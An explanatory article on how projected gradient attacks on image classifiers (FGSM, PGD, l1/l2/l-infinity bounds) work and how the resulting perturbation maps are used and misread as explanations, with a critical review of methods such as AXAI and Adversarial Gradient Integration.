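# Projected adversarial perturbations as explanations of image classifiers

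## Adversarial perturbations, projection and explanation maps

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, to the input of a machine-learning model, computed to alter the model's output. In the best-known cases, which come from image recognition, a photograph looks the same to a person but a neural network puts it in the wrong category. Researchers first studied these perturbations as a security problem, and some of them then saw that the same procedure might help explain the network. The perturbation is computed from the network's gradients, so a picture of it, called a perturbation map, might show what the network associates with a category. Researchers disagree about how far such a map can be interpreted. Some read it as a guide to the important parts of an image, and others as a drawing of a class. Some trust it only for networks with special training, and some think that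 a limit on pixel changes is too weak a constraint to produce anything readable.

### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "school bus". The image is a row of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Here, each number lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright).

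People train a classifier by lowering a loss L(x, y), which is large when the model assigns image x a low probability of class y. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use the common choice, cross-entropy, which equals −log p(y | x). A probability of 0.9 for the right class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

Training changes the model's weights while the image stays fixed, whereas an attack changes the image while the weights stay fixed. The attacker uses backpropagation, as in training, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that value. If the entry is positive, slightly increasing the value raises the loss.

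The perturbation δ is the changed image minus the original. Its budget ε is the largest size the attacker allows, measured in a stated norm (a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers). Under an l-infinity bound, ε limits how much any single pixel value can change. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give 8/255 as the standard l-infinity budget, about 3% of the range from dark to bright.

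### From one step to many

The earliest attacks on deep networks needed an expensive optimisation for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula. For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for value i. Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ goes to its limit in the direction of its gradient:

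δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought this was why networks are vulnerable at all, because thousands of changes that are each too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

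The one-step method uses the gradient at x, which describes the loss only near x, and a full step of size ε may go well beyond that region. Kurakin and colleagues took small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping every pixel value that differed from the original by more than ε. On the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, they changed each value by 1 per step and fixed the number of steps in advance at the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. For ε below 48, the iterative method fooled the classifier more often than the one-step method, and its finer changes left the picture intact. Above that, it stopped improving. The one-step method reduced accuracy almost to zero at ε = 128, but it added so much noise that people could not recognise the picture either.

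Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this iterative attack is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for large constrained optimisation problems. The attack increases the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative of the loss. They also started from random points inside the budget, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had started from the original image.

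### The projection, exactly

PGD alternates a step with a projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Two conditions define the allowed set here. The image must stay within the budget of the original x, and its values must remain valid, between 0 and 1. Together they give the pixel-bound set. If xᵗ is the image after t steps, α the step size and Π the projection, the update under an l-infinity bound is

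xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

and Π clips each pixel value i to the interval

[ max(0, xᵢ − ε), min(1, xᵢ + ε) ].

Clipping gives the exact projection onto this set. The squared distance from a point u outside the set to a point z inside it is the sum of (zᵢ − uᵢ)² over all pixel values. Each of the two conditions restricts one value at a time, so the range allowed for one value doesn't depend on the others. One can therefore minimise each term of the sum separately, and the nearest point of an interval to a number outside it is the closer endpoint. *LP-SparseMAP* (2020), a paper on structured prediction, gives the general result that projection onto a box splits into independent one-dimensional problems.

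A bound that applies to the pixels jointly does not have this property. Suppose the budget limits the sum of all the changes (an l1 bound) to 0.40, the original has two pixels (0.90, 0.50), and a step has landed on (1.30, 0.80). A common shortcut first projects onto the budget, which shrinks both changes by 0.15 and gives (1.15, 0.65), and then clips to valid values, which gives (1.00, 0.65). The nearest allowed point is (1.00, 0.80), and the shortcut leaves 0.15 of the budget unused. Croce and Hein proved that the shortcut cannot reach part of the allowed set, and in almost all of their tests the exact projection made the attacks stronger.

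The following l-infinity example shows two steps on three pixel values (0.97, 0.40, 0.60), with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.06. It assumes that the gradient signs stay at (+, −, +).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Allowed interval | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Step 1, before clipping | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
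| Step 1, after clipping | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Step 2, before clipping | 1.06 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Step 2, after clipping | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Perturbation | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

In this example, the signs in the last row carry information about the model, but the sizes come from the original image and the budget, so they don't measure how important each pixel is. Pixel 1 moved about a third as much as the other two because it was nearly white to begin with and could get only 0.03 brighter. Pixels 2 and 3 moved by equal amounts because the update uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the result would be the same if one entry were a thousand times the other.

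### Adversarial training

The attack is also used in adversarial training, where the training images include perturbed ones that are recomputed as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on images from their one-step attack, and a network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training more generally as a min-max problem, where the goal is to find the weights that minimise the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over the training data. PGD approximates the inner maximisation, and ordinary training on the images it produces performs the outer minimisation.

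A robust model is one whose output rarely changes under small perturbations, and a standard model is one trained without a defence against them. Robustness always refers to a particular norm and budget, and it comes in degrees. In 2017, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks, which was a very good result at the time.

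### From fooling to explaining

The same update rule can produce perturbations for attacks and for explanations, but the other design choices change. An attacker wants a wrong answer and only needs the perturbation to go unnoticed, whereas a perturbation used as an explanation must be visible and meaningful.

The attacks so far increase the loss of the correct class and accept whatever wrong class results. Kurakin and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a photograph collection with many classes, this often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore added a targeted version, which uses the loss of a chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the probability of that class rises. When a perturbation is used as an explanation, the choice of target determines what it explains. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Controllably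 Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, work with images that a robust network has misclassified. A perturbation towards the network's wrong answer is meant to bring out the features behind the mistake, and one towards the right answer is meant to bring out what could have corrected it.

The budget no longer has to keep the change invisible. To explain a single prediction, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis choose a small budget that preserves the original content. To find out what a network has learned about a class, they choose a large one that allows whole features to appear. Their l2 budgets (l2 is ordinary straight-line distance) are 12 for errors and 35 for classes, or about 0.03 and 0.09 per pixel value if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image. According to Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, repeated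 projection to stay within the bound also amplifies the patterns that push the classifier most strongly towards the target.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the iterative attack as ending at the first step that changes the predicted class. Stopping there is enough to fool the classifier but probably too early to explain it, because the perturbation has only just moved the image across the boundary between two classes. Akhtar and colleagues iterate for longer and report that geometric patterns become visible as the steps accumulate. It is safer to fix the number of steps beforehand, because an analyst who continues until the picture looks right lets their own judgment influence the result.

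The perturbation that PGD finds depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts around the same image and found nearly equal final losses, but the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, about what one would expect of unrelated directions. An attacker can use any of these perturbations, but someone reading them as explanation maps has to ask which one is the explanation. Always starting from the unchanged image makes the answer repeatable but not unique.

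### Where, what, and what if

What the analyst keeps at the end also varies, and the literature uses the word "explanation" for three rather different products.

One kind of explanation is a saliency map, an image that scores each input pixel or region by its importance to the model's output. Many methods compute it directly from gradients, without an attack. Rahnama and Tseng (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, derive one from an attack with an l2 budget. They subtract the original image from the attacked one, keep only the strongest changes, and highlight the segments of the photograph where those changes are densest. The viewer sees these segments of the original photograph, and the perturbation is used only to select them.

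Akhtar and colleagues use a perturbation to show what a classifier associates with a class. They display the perturbation and look for shapes in it, such as the outlines of nails that emerged when they attacked VGG-16, a well-known image network, with "nail" as the target. They compute one perturbation over many images because they argue that a perturbation fitted to a single image reflects that image too much and the classifier too little. The resulting picture does not mark a location in any photograph or explain any particular prediction.

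The remaining product is the changed image. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that shows what would have led the model to a different output. Every successful adversarial example meets this definition, but a person learns very little from one if the change looks like faint static. In an example from Roberts and Tsiligkaridis, their network mistook a sidewinder, a kind of rattlesnake, for a horned viper. Pushing the image towards "sidewinder" strengthened the blotches on the snake's skin. They also use "counterfactual" more loosely for images pushed further towards the wrong answer, where the output stays the same. Their optimiser, the Frank–Wolfe method, respects the budget without a projection step but solves the same kind of bounded problem.

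All three can fail by pleasing the viewer without describing the model. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, whether or not people find it plausible. The word "faithful" is used for claims of different strength. Akhtar and colleagues call their technique faithful to the model because it refines the perturbation using only the model and the perturbation itself, with no outside assumptions about how objects look. This is a good reason to think that the patterns come from the model and the input images, but it does not yet establish that the model uses those patterns to classify an ordinary photograph.

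Goodfellow and colleagues gave a very early example of the opposite case, a perturbation that accurately reflects the model but is unreadable to people. They trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The sign attack is exact for such a model, because the best l-infinity perturbation is the pattern of signs of the model's weights, or that pattern with every sign flipped. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A person looking at the same pattern as an image would not readily recognise a 3, a 7 or the difference between them.

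## How the choice of bound shapes the map

The unreadable pattern for 3s and 7s would have looked different under another kind of bound, even with the same weights. The bound's effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where one can calculate the best perturbation exactly and compare it with the weights.

### One model, three maps

Suppose a model scores an image x by w · x, the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Adding a perturbation δ changes any image's score by w · δ. We want the δ that raises the score most within a bound ε, ignoring for now that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

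Under an l-infinity bound, the perturbation that most increases a linear function with weights w moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This is the same sign pattern as in the one-step attack, with w as the gradient. The increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is called the l1 norm of w. The same result appears in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), a paper on the algorithms that train networks.

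An l2 bound limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. Among perturbations of that length, w · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as w. Each pixel then changes in proportion to its weight, and the gain is ε times the l2 norm of w.

An l1 bound limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Changing pixel i by one unit in the right direction raises the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker raises the score most by changing only the pixel with the largest |wᵢ|. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) describes the same three outcomes for a single step on a neural network, with the gradient in place of w.

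With w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, the results are:

| Bound | Pixel 1 (weight 0.5) | Pixel 2 (weight −0.2) | Pixel 3 (weight 0.1) | Score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | +0.100 | −0.100 | +0.100 | 0.080 |
| l2 | +0.091 | −0.037 | +0.018 | 0.055 |
| l1 | +0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |

A budget of 0.1 allows much more change in the l-infinity norm than in the others, so the gains don't show that l-infinity is the most efficient choice. The l-infinity perturbation in the table has an l2 length of 0.173, and an l2 attacker with that budget would have gained 0.095.

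The three bounds are all p-norm bounds. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the best perturbation for any p-norm: the size of each pixel's change is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The power is 0 for l-infinity and 1 for l2, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Pixel 1, which has five times the weight of pixel 3, gets the same change under l-infinity, five times the change under l2, and 25 times the change at p = 1.5. The analyst's choice of bound therefore determines how strongly differences in weight show up in the map. At p = 1, the map may not be unique, because if several pixels tie for the largest weight, any way of dividing the budget among them is equally good.

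### Saturation

A map is saturated when nearly every pixel value has moved by the full budget. Such a map shows the direction in which each value moved but doesn't rank the values by their contribution to the gain. In the example, pixels 1 and 3 look identical, although one contributes 0.050 and the other 0.010.

Perturbations computed for real networks also tend to reach the limits of the bound. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD until it converged on an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, with a budget ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Most of the changes ended at plus or minus ε, and they found much the same on ImageNet. They then built an attack that searches only for the best pattern of plus and minus ε. On 100 sample images, one version of this search reached about the same loss as PGD, and another did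 slightly better. Since the attack works without intermediate sizes, those sizes probably contain little information.

When a colour image's perturbation is saturated, each of a pixel's three channels has moved up or down by ε, so the change at any pixel is one of only eight colours. This fits Roberts and Tsiligkaridis's description of l-infinity perturbations as dense, jagged and hard to interpret. A saturated map can still contain a shape if neighbouring pixels move in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether that shape affects the model more than the noise beside it.

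*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports a test that bears on whether a sum over linear weights can describe a deep network. In the experiments, PGD could change only a random subset of the pixel values. Attacking a quarter of the values succeeded about as often as attacking all of them with a quarter of the budget under l-infinity, or half the budget under l2. Both rules follow from the linear formulas, and they held closely for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. They are also what one would expect if the effect of an l-infinity perturbation came from a very large number of small contributions. A ranking of those contributions would be most useful in that case, but a saturated map doesn't provide one.

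### Pixels that run out of room

Now restore the valid range and give the three pixels their original values from the earlier PGD example (0.97, 0.40 and 0.60), so that pixel 1 can brighten by only 0.03. The best perturbations become:

| Bound | Pixel 1 (weight 0.5) | Pixel 2 (weight −0.2) | Pixel 3 (weight 0.1) | Score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | +0.030 | −0.100 | +0.100 | 0.045 |
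| l2 | +0.030 | −0.085 | +0.043 | 0.036 |
| l1 | +0.030 | −0.070 | 0 | 0.029 |

Pixel 1 has the largest weight, but it now shows the smallest change under l-infinity and l2, and less than half the change of pixel 2 under l1. The model is the same as before, and the two tables differ because of the photograph's exposure. If the photograph had been a little darker, pixel 1 would have changed by the full amount.

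Under l1, when the pixel with the largest weight reaches the limit of its valid range, the remaining budget passes to the pixel with the next-largest weight, and so on down the list. Croce and Hein proved this and showed that, if the original pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average number of values the best step changes is more than twice the budget for a reasonable range of budgets. With their budget of 12, the best step changes on average more than 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image, compared with one if the valid range is ignored.

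Under l-infinity, the problem becomes more common as the budget ε grows. If pixel values were evenly spread and the directions of change were random, a fraction ε of the values would reach 0 or 1 before changing by the full budget. That is about 3% of values at a budget of 8/255 and 10% at 0.1. In a real photograph, these values cluster in bright skies, white backgrounds and deep shadows, so the outline of an overexposed region can appear in the map even if the region has no special importance to the model's output. An analyst can check for this by marking every value that is exactly 0 or 1 in the perturbed image.

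### When the gradient changes along the way

For a neural network, the linear formula is only an approximation. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a single sign step, the approximation's error shrinks with the square of ε. When ε is very small, the map is therefore little more than the signs of the gradient at the original image.

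With larger budgets and many steps, the gradient changes as the image moves. As long as no value has reached a limit, the total change at pixel value i is simply

δᵢ = α × (number of upward steps − number of downward steps),

where α is the step size. The map is then graded, but the grades measure how consistently the gradient keeps its sign and not how large it is. Take ten steps of 0.01. A value whose gradient entry stays at +0.001 throughout ends at +0.10. A value whose entry is +2 in six steps and −1 in the other four ends at +0.02, although its average gradient is 800 times larger.

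Once values reach the limit, the order of the steps also matters. With a budget of 0.04 and steps of 0.01, eight upward steps followed by two downward ones end at +0.02, because clipping cancels half of the upward movement. Two downward steps followed by eight upward ones end at +0.04. The same ten signs therefore produce different maps, with later steps counting for more than earlier ones.

### What each setting does

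The step size and the number of steps together determine whether the map can saturate. If their product is smaller than ε, a run that starts at the original image never uses its full budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well short of ε. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked a detector of phishing websites with budgets from 0 to 0.3. At 0.3, the one-step method reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.30, while PGD reduced it only to 0.72. Their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which add up to at most 0.1 from an unchanged input. This short path is a simpler explanation for the weak attack than the projection, which they considered the main cause. For six of their ten budgets, PGD could not reach the limit,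 so the projection had no effect, and a map made at a nominal budget of 0.3 would have been identical to one made at 0.15.

An attack with few steps gives a coarse map. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with steps of a quarter of the budget ε and needed a median of only three steps to fool it. After three such steps from the original image, the change to each pixel value can only be ±0.25ε or ±0.75ε, unless the limits of the valid pixel range restrict it.

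A different problem with long runs is that they can get stuck in a cycle. Doldo and colleagues found that this often happens when PGD fails to fool a network. With a fixed step size and no randomness, each perturbation of an image determines the next, so a run that returns to an earlier perturbation will repeat the same steps forever. The cycles were mostly short on ImageNet, while cycles of four or more steps were much more common on CIFAR10. In one CIFAR10 example with a cycle of two, the similarity between successive sign patterns settled at about 0.7 (where 1 means identical), which means that about 15% of the signs reversed at every step. Stopping one step later would change about 15% of the map's values by a full step size, for no reason connected with the image or the class. Averaging the map over a whole cycle would remove this variation.

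Starting from a random point inside the budget initially changes each pixel value, typically by about 0.58ε. This noise disappears from values that later reach a limit but remains in those whose upward and downward steps cancel, so the finished map is grainiest where the gradient was least consistent. Averaging over 25 starts would reduce the leftover noise to about 0.12ε, but the average is a less effective perturbation than the individual results. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along the line between pairs of PGD results for the same image and found that it dropped in the middle, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

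A larger budget takes the image further from the one the analyst wanted to explain. Mądry and colleagues found that as the perturbations grew, they correlated less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. This supports keeping the budget small when explaining a single prediction.

### Keeping relative sizes

There are three common ways to avoid the equal changes that the sign step makes. The simplest is to use l2 steps, which follow the gradient itself, with an l2 budget. If the perturbation is too long, the projection shrinks every change by the same factor, so the ratios between pixels stay the same. Rahnama and Tseng's saliency method uses l2 steps. The l2 maps are smoother, according to Roberts and Tsiligkaridis, but still dense. An l2 budget also sets no separate limit for each pixel, so the valid range may be the only limit on a value with a very large gradient.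 The artefact described above can then affect the pixels that matter most.

Akhtar and colleagues keep an l-infinity budget as an option but divide each step by its largest entry. For the weights in the example, the step is (1, −0.4, 0.2) instead of (1, −1, 1). This preserves the entries' relative sizes within a step, though not necessarily in the finished map. If every step were the same and the l-infinity budget were 10, pixel 1 would reach its limit after 10 steps, pixel 2 after 25 and pixel 3 after 50. The map would then be as saturated as one made from signs.

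The step they divide is a running average of the gradient over the square root of a running average of its square, as in the Adam training algorithm, rather than the raw gradient. A gradient entry that stays at 0.01 gives a ratio of 1, and so does one that stays at 100. An entry that alternates between 3 and −1 has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 5, so its ratio is about 0.45. The relative sizes in these steps therefore measure how consistent the gradient is across steps and images, much like the graded maps from sign steps. They don't measure the size of a pixel's influence, though its consistency may well be useful to know.

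Sparse bounds leave most of the image unchanged. Projection onto an l1 budget, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes, shrinks all changes by the same amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. Projecting changes of (0.10, −0.04, 0.02) onto a budget of 0.08 shrinks the first two by 0.03 and sets the third to zero, giving (0.07, −0.01, 0). A pixel is blank in such a map when its change falls below a threshold that depends on the budget, and it may still influence the model.

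Exact l1 steps change one pixel value at a time, which is too slow for large images. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis therefore change a chosen percentage of the values at each step, those with the largest gradients. They use only the signs of these gradients, so the selected values all change by the same amount at each step, and a value stands out in the map by being selected repeatedly. Croce and Hein use the same kind of step in their attack, starting with 20% of the values and selecting fewer as it runs.

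The choice of bound can change what an analyst concludes about a network. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used the same robust network to draw classes on noise images, once with their sparse steps and once with an l2 budget. For "white shark", the sparse steps produced a fin and a black-and-white body. The l2 steps seemed to add a diving cage, which suggests that many training photographs were taken from inside one. An analyst with only the sparse maps would have missed this possible bias. For "mushroom", the sparse steps produced whole mushrooms with caps and stems, while the l2 steps produced mostly the texture of gills. But the horn of the rhinoceros beetle and the wing stripes of the jay appeared under both bounds. Four classes are a small sample, but a feature that appears under both bounds is better evidence about the network than one that appears under only one.

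### How the map is displayed

Perturbations are usually too faint to see directly, so every published map involves a choice about brightness. Akhtar and colleagues multiply the changes by 10, add 128 so that "no change" appears as mid-grey, and cut off anything outside 0–255. With a budget of 10, changes of up to 4% of the brightness range in either direction produce a picture that runs from 28 to 228, most of the range from black to white. With their budget of 15, all changes above about 13 appear as pure white or pure black, so the display itself adds some saturation. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis magnify the perturbations in their error explanations by 5, so the apparent strength of a pattern cannot be compared between the two papers.

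Re-centring on grey keeps the direction of each change, which a map of absolute sizes loses. The reader still needs to know the sign convention. Akhtar and colleagues' algorithm subtracts its perturbation from the image, so a direct picture of the stored perturbation shows the change the network receives with its sign reversed.

Rescaling each map separately to span black to white is riskier, because a map whose largest change is 0.001 then looks as strong as one whose largest change is 0.1. A fixed magnification, stated next to the budget, avoids this. It also helps to display a map of random plus and minus signs at the same budget in the same way. Its contrast will match that of a fully saturated perturbation map, so only the arrangement of light and dark areas can provide evidence about the model.

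## The view that attacked pixels mark the important input regions

The simplest way to read a perturbation is to look at where it is largest. An attack with a limited budget has the most effect when it changes the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive. On this view, the pixels that an attack changes most show which parts of the image the model relies on, even if nobody can recognise a shape in the perturbation. Rahnama and Tseng argue that anyone who knows how to fool a model must also know what it "may be thinking". They accept that an attack changes nearly every pixel, and claim only that it changes the important ones strongly.

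### AXAI step by step

Their method, AXAI (Adversarial Explanations for Artificial Intelligence systems), turns this claim into a saliency map.

AXAI begins with an untargeted PGD attack, usually of 20 steps, with an l2 budget. Subtracting the original image from the attacked one gives the change in each pixel value, which can be positive or negative. AXAI keeps roughly the 15% of changes that darkened the image most and the 15% that brightened it most. It then records only whether each value was strongly attacked, ignoring the sign and exact size of the change.

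A separate program, QuickShift, divides the photograph into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. AXAI then calculates each segment's density by dividing its number of strongly attacked values by its total number of values. A segment with 180 strongly attacked values out of 400 has a density of 0.45 and ranks above one with 700 out of 2,000, which has a density of 0.35. The user chooses a number K, and the explanation consists of the K densest segments, cut out of the original photograph.

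The l2 budget is essential here, because a saturated l-infinity perturbation has no tails to pick out.

Rahnama and Tseng chose the 15% threshold by experiment. They took the clean versions of images that had been attacked successfully and attacked only the values in the outermost α% at each end of the distribution. They raised α from zero until the prediction changed, which happened at about 15 on average. To justify using one threshold for every image, they showed that the distributions of changes across a dataset are roughly symmetric and have similar quantiles. In the longer version of their paper, they took this as evidence that attacks consistently target the most influential segments. But these distributions don't record where the changes are, so moving the changes to random places in the image would leave the distributions the same.

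### The re-attack test

The main evidence for AXAI comes from experiments that attack only some pixel values. Rahnama and Tseng sorted the values by how the first attack had changed them, attacked either the tails or the middle of this ordering, and measured the remaining accuracy. They tested AlexNet, an older network with fairly few layers, on CIFAR10, and ResNet34, a deeper network, on ImageNet.

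The table below orders their eight tests by the share of the total squared change that each group of values would hold if the changes followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve. This share is in the second column and doesn't come from their paper. It uses squared changes because an l2 attack on a linear model changes each value in proportion to its weight, so a value's contribution to the attack is proportional to the square of its change.

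| Values attacked | Share of squared change | Accuracy, CIFAR10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the outer 1% at each end | 86% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Outer 15% at each end | 78% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Outer 10% at each end | 65% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| All but the outer 5% at each end | 56% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Outer 5% at each end | 44% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| All but the outer 10% at each end | 35% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
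| All but the outer 15% at each end | 22% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Outer 1% at each end | 14% | 0.92 | 0.80 |

One CIFAR10 entry clearly breaks the trend. Attacking all but the outer 10% at each end left an accuracy of 0.26, while attacking all but the outer 5% left 0.50. The second group contains the first, so a good attack on it should lower accuracy at least as much. The 0.50 may be a copying error, since the entry next to it in the original table, for the outer 10%, is also 0.50, but both versions of the paper print it.

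The strongly attacked 30% of values have the largest effect on the prediction, as Rahnama and Tseng conclude. On ImageNet, attacking those values left an accuracy of 0.07, while attacking the other 70% left 0.88. These values, which form the tails of the distribution, had to be the most effective because the attack made its largest changes where the gradient was largest. With a few exceptions, the CIFAR10 results closely match the calculated shares. On ImageNet, the tails had somewhat more effect than calculated, which fits Rahnama and Tseng's observation that the real distributions have heavier tails than a normal curve.

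The calculation doesn't use location, so a linear model with large weights scattered over the image would produce nearly the same table. The test shows that some pixel values are much easier to exploit than others, but it can't show that these values form regions or that the regions matter for anything except this attack. It also uses the same kind of attack to select the values and to confirm the selection.

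### What the attack and the segments contribute

Repeated projected steps add little to an AXAI explanation. Rahnama and Tseng compared PGD with a single l2 step on an ImageNet photograph and got explanations that looked exactly the same. They present this as a sign of consistency, but a single l2 step from the original image is the gradient multiplied by a constant, so AXAI could have found the same segments without a multi-step attack. Dividing the image into 50 times as many segments revealed small differences between 10 and 40 steps of PGD that the coarser segments had averaged away.

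Much of the visual coherence also comes from the segments. QuickShift uses only the photograph's colours and positions, so its segments tend to follow the edge of a door, a head or a patch of sky. A viewer shown ten such segments will see recognisable parts of objects whether or not the network uses them. Rahnama and Tseng found that the quality of the explanation differed between two QuickShift settings, which divided a picture of a castle into 73 and 81 segments. On small CIFAR10 images, overly large segments easily merged the object with its background.

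Ranking by density can also favor small segments by chance. If the strongly attacked 30% of values were spread at random, the density of a segment with 100 values would typically differ from 0.30 by about 0.046, and that of a segment with 2,500 values by only about 0.009, so small segments would fill the top of the list. Shuffling the perturbation and running the ranking again would show whether the real densities exceed the shuffled ones.

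Rahnama and Tseng ran one test that doesn't depend on an attack. They blurred the top five segments of every image in the ImageNet test set, and ResNet34's accuracy fell to 43%. Blurring the sixth to tenth segments instead caused a 22% drop. The first figure is an accuracy and the second is a drop in accuracy, so they can't be compared directly without the accuracy on unblurred images. The test also didn't include randomly chosen segments of similar size, and blurring almost any five segments would probably lower accuracy somewhat. Still, this is better evidence than the re-attack test, because it checks whether the segments matter under a different kind of change.

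Rahnama and Tseng's best example is a photograph that ResNet34 classified as a convertible until the attack changed the classification to "sports car". AXAI highlighted the doors, and blurring them also changed the classification to "sports car". Rahnama and Tseng point out that both kinds of car have similar wheels, so changing the wheels would not help the attack much. AXAI therefore highlights what separates the predicted class from its nearest competitor, and it would leave out the wheels even if they were vital for recognising a car at all. Similarly, when the attack made a speech recogniser confuse "three" with "tree", AXAI highlighted the opening "thr". A user who doesn't know the competing class could easily misread either result as a general explanation of the prediction.

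AXAI is certainly fast. Rahnama and Tseng timed it on ResNet34 against two popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the image, and SHAP divides credit for the output among the inputs using an idea from game theory. The times are presumably per image:

| | One CPU | One GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 105 s | 5.8 s |
| SHAP (gradient version) | 35 s | 3.8 s |
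| AXAI (20 PGD steps) | 6.6 s | 1.7 s |

The three methods often highlighted similar areas, such as the eyes of an Egyptian cat. LIME and AXAI used the same segmentation program in these comparisons, which makes their highlighted segments more likely to match.

### Adding up gradients along the attack

AXAI uses only the final adversarial image, whereas *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) uses the attack's entire path.

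Gradients can miss inputs that contribute to a model's output. Suppose the output rises with an input until the input reaches 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire output. An attack's first step measures only how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input, which can differ from how much each input contributes.

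Integrated gradients, an established method, deals with this by adding up gradients between a reference image x′ and the actual image x. The score for pixel value j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂fᵗ(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xⱼ da,

where fᵗ is the model's output for the predicted class t and a runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. The reference is usually black. A black pixel in the photograph then has xⱼ − x′ⱼ = 0 and gets a score of zero, however important it is. In an example from Pan and colleagues, integrated gradients failed to highlight the shadowed body of an elephant.

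Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) replaces the reference with an adversarial example and the straight line with the path of a targeted attack. If γ(a) is the path from the adversarial example back to the image, the score is

AGIⱼ = ∫₀¹ [∂fᵗ(γ(a))/∂γⱼ] × [dγⱼ(a)/da] da.

The program chooses a false class i and takes sign steps that raise its output. At each step, for each pixel j, it multiplies the change in the pixel's value by the gradient of the true class, reverses the sign, and adds the result to a running total. The run stops when the model predicts class i or after a fixed number of steps. The algorithm has no perturbation budget or projection step. The program repeats this for other false classes and adds the resulting maps together.

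If two pixel values both rise by 0.05 in each of three steps, the final perturbation is +0.15 for both, so they look the same on a perturbation map. Their AGI scores can still differ. If the gradient of the true class's output is −1, −3 and −2 over the three steps for the first value, its score is 0.05 × (1 + 3 + 2) = 0.30. If the gradient stays at −0.2 for the second, its score is 0.03. AGI thus recovers the relative gradient sizes that sign steps remove. If the steps are small enough, the scores of all pixel values add up to the drop in the true class's output between the image and the adversarial example.

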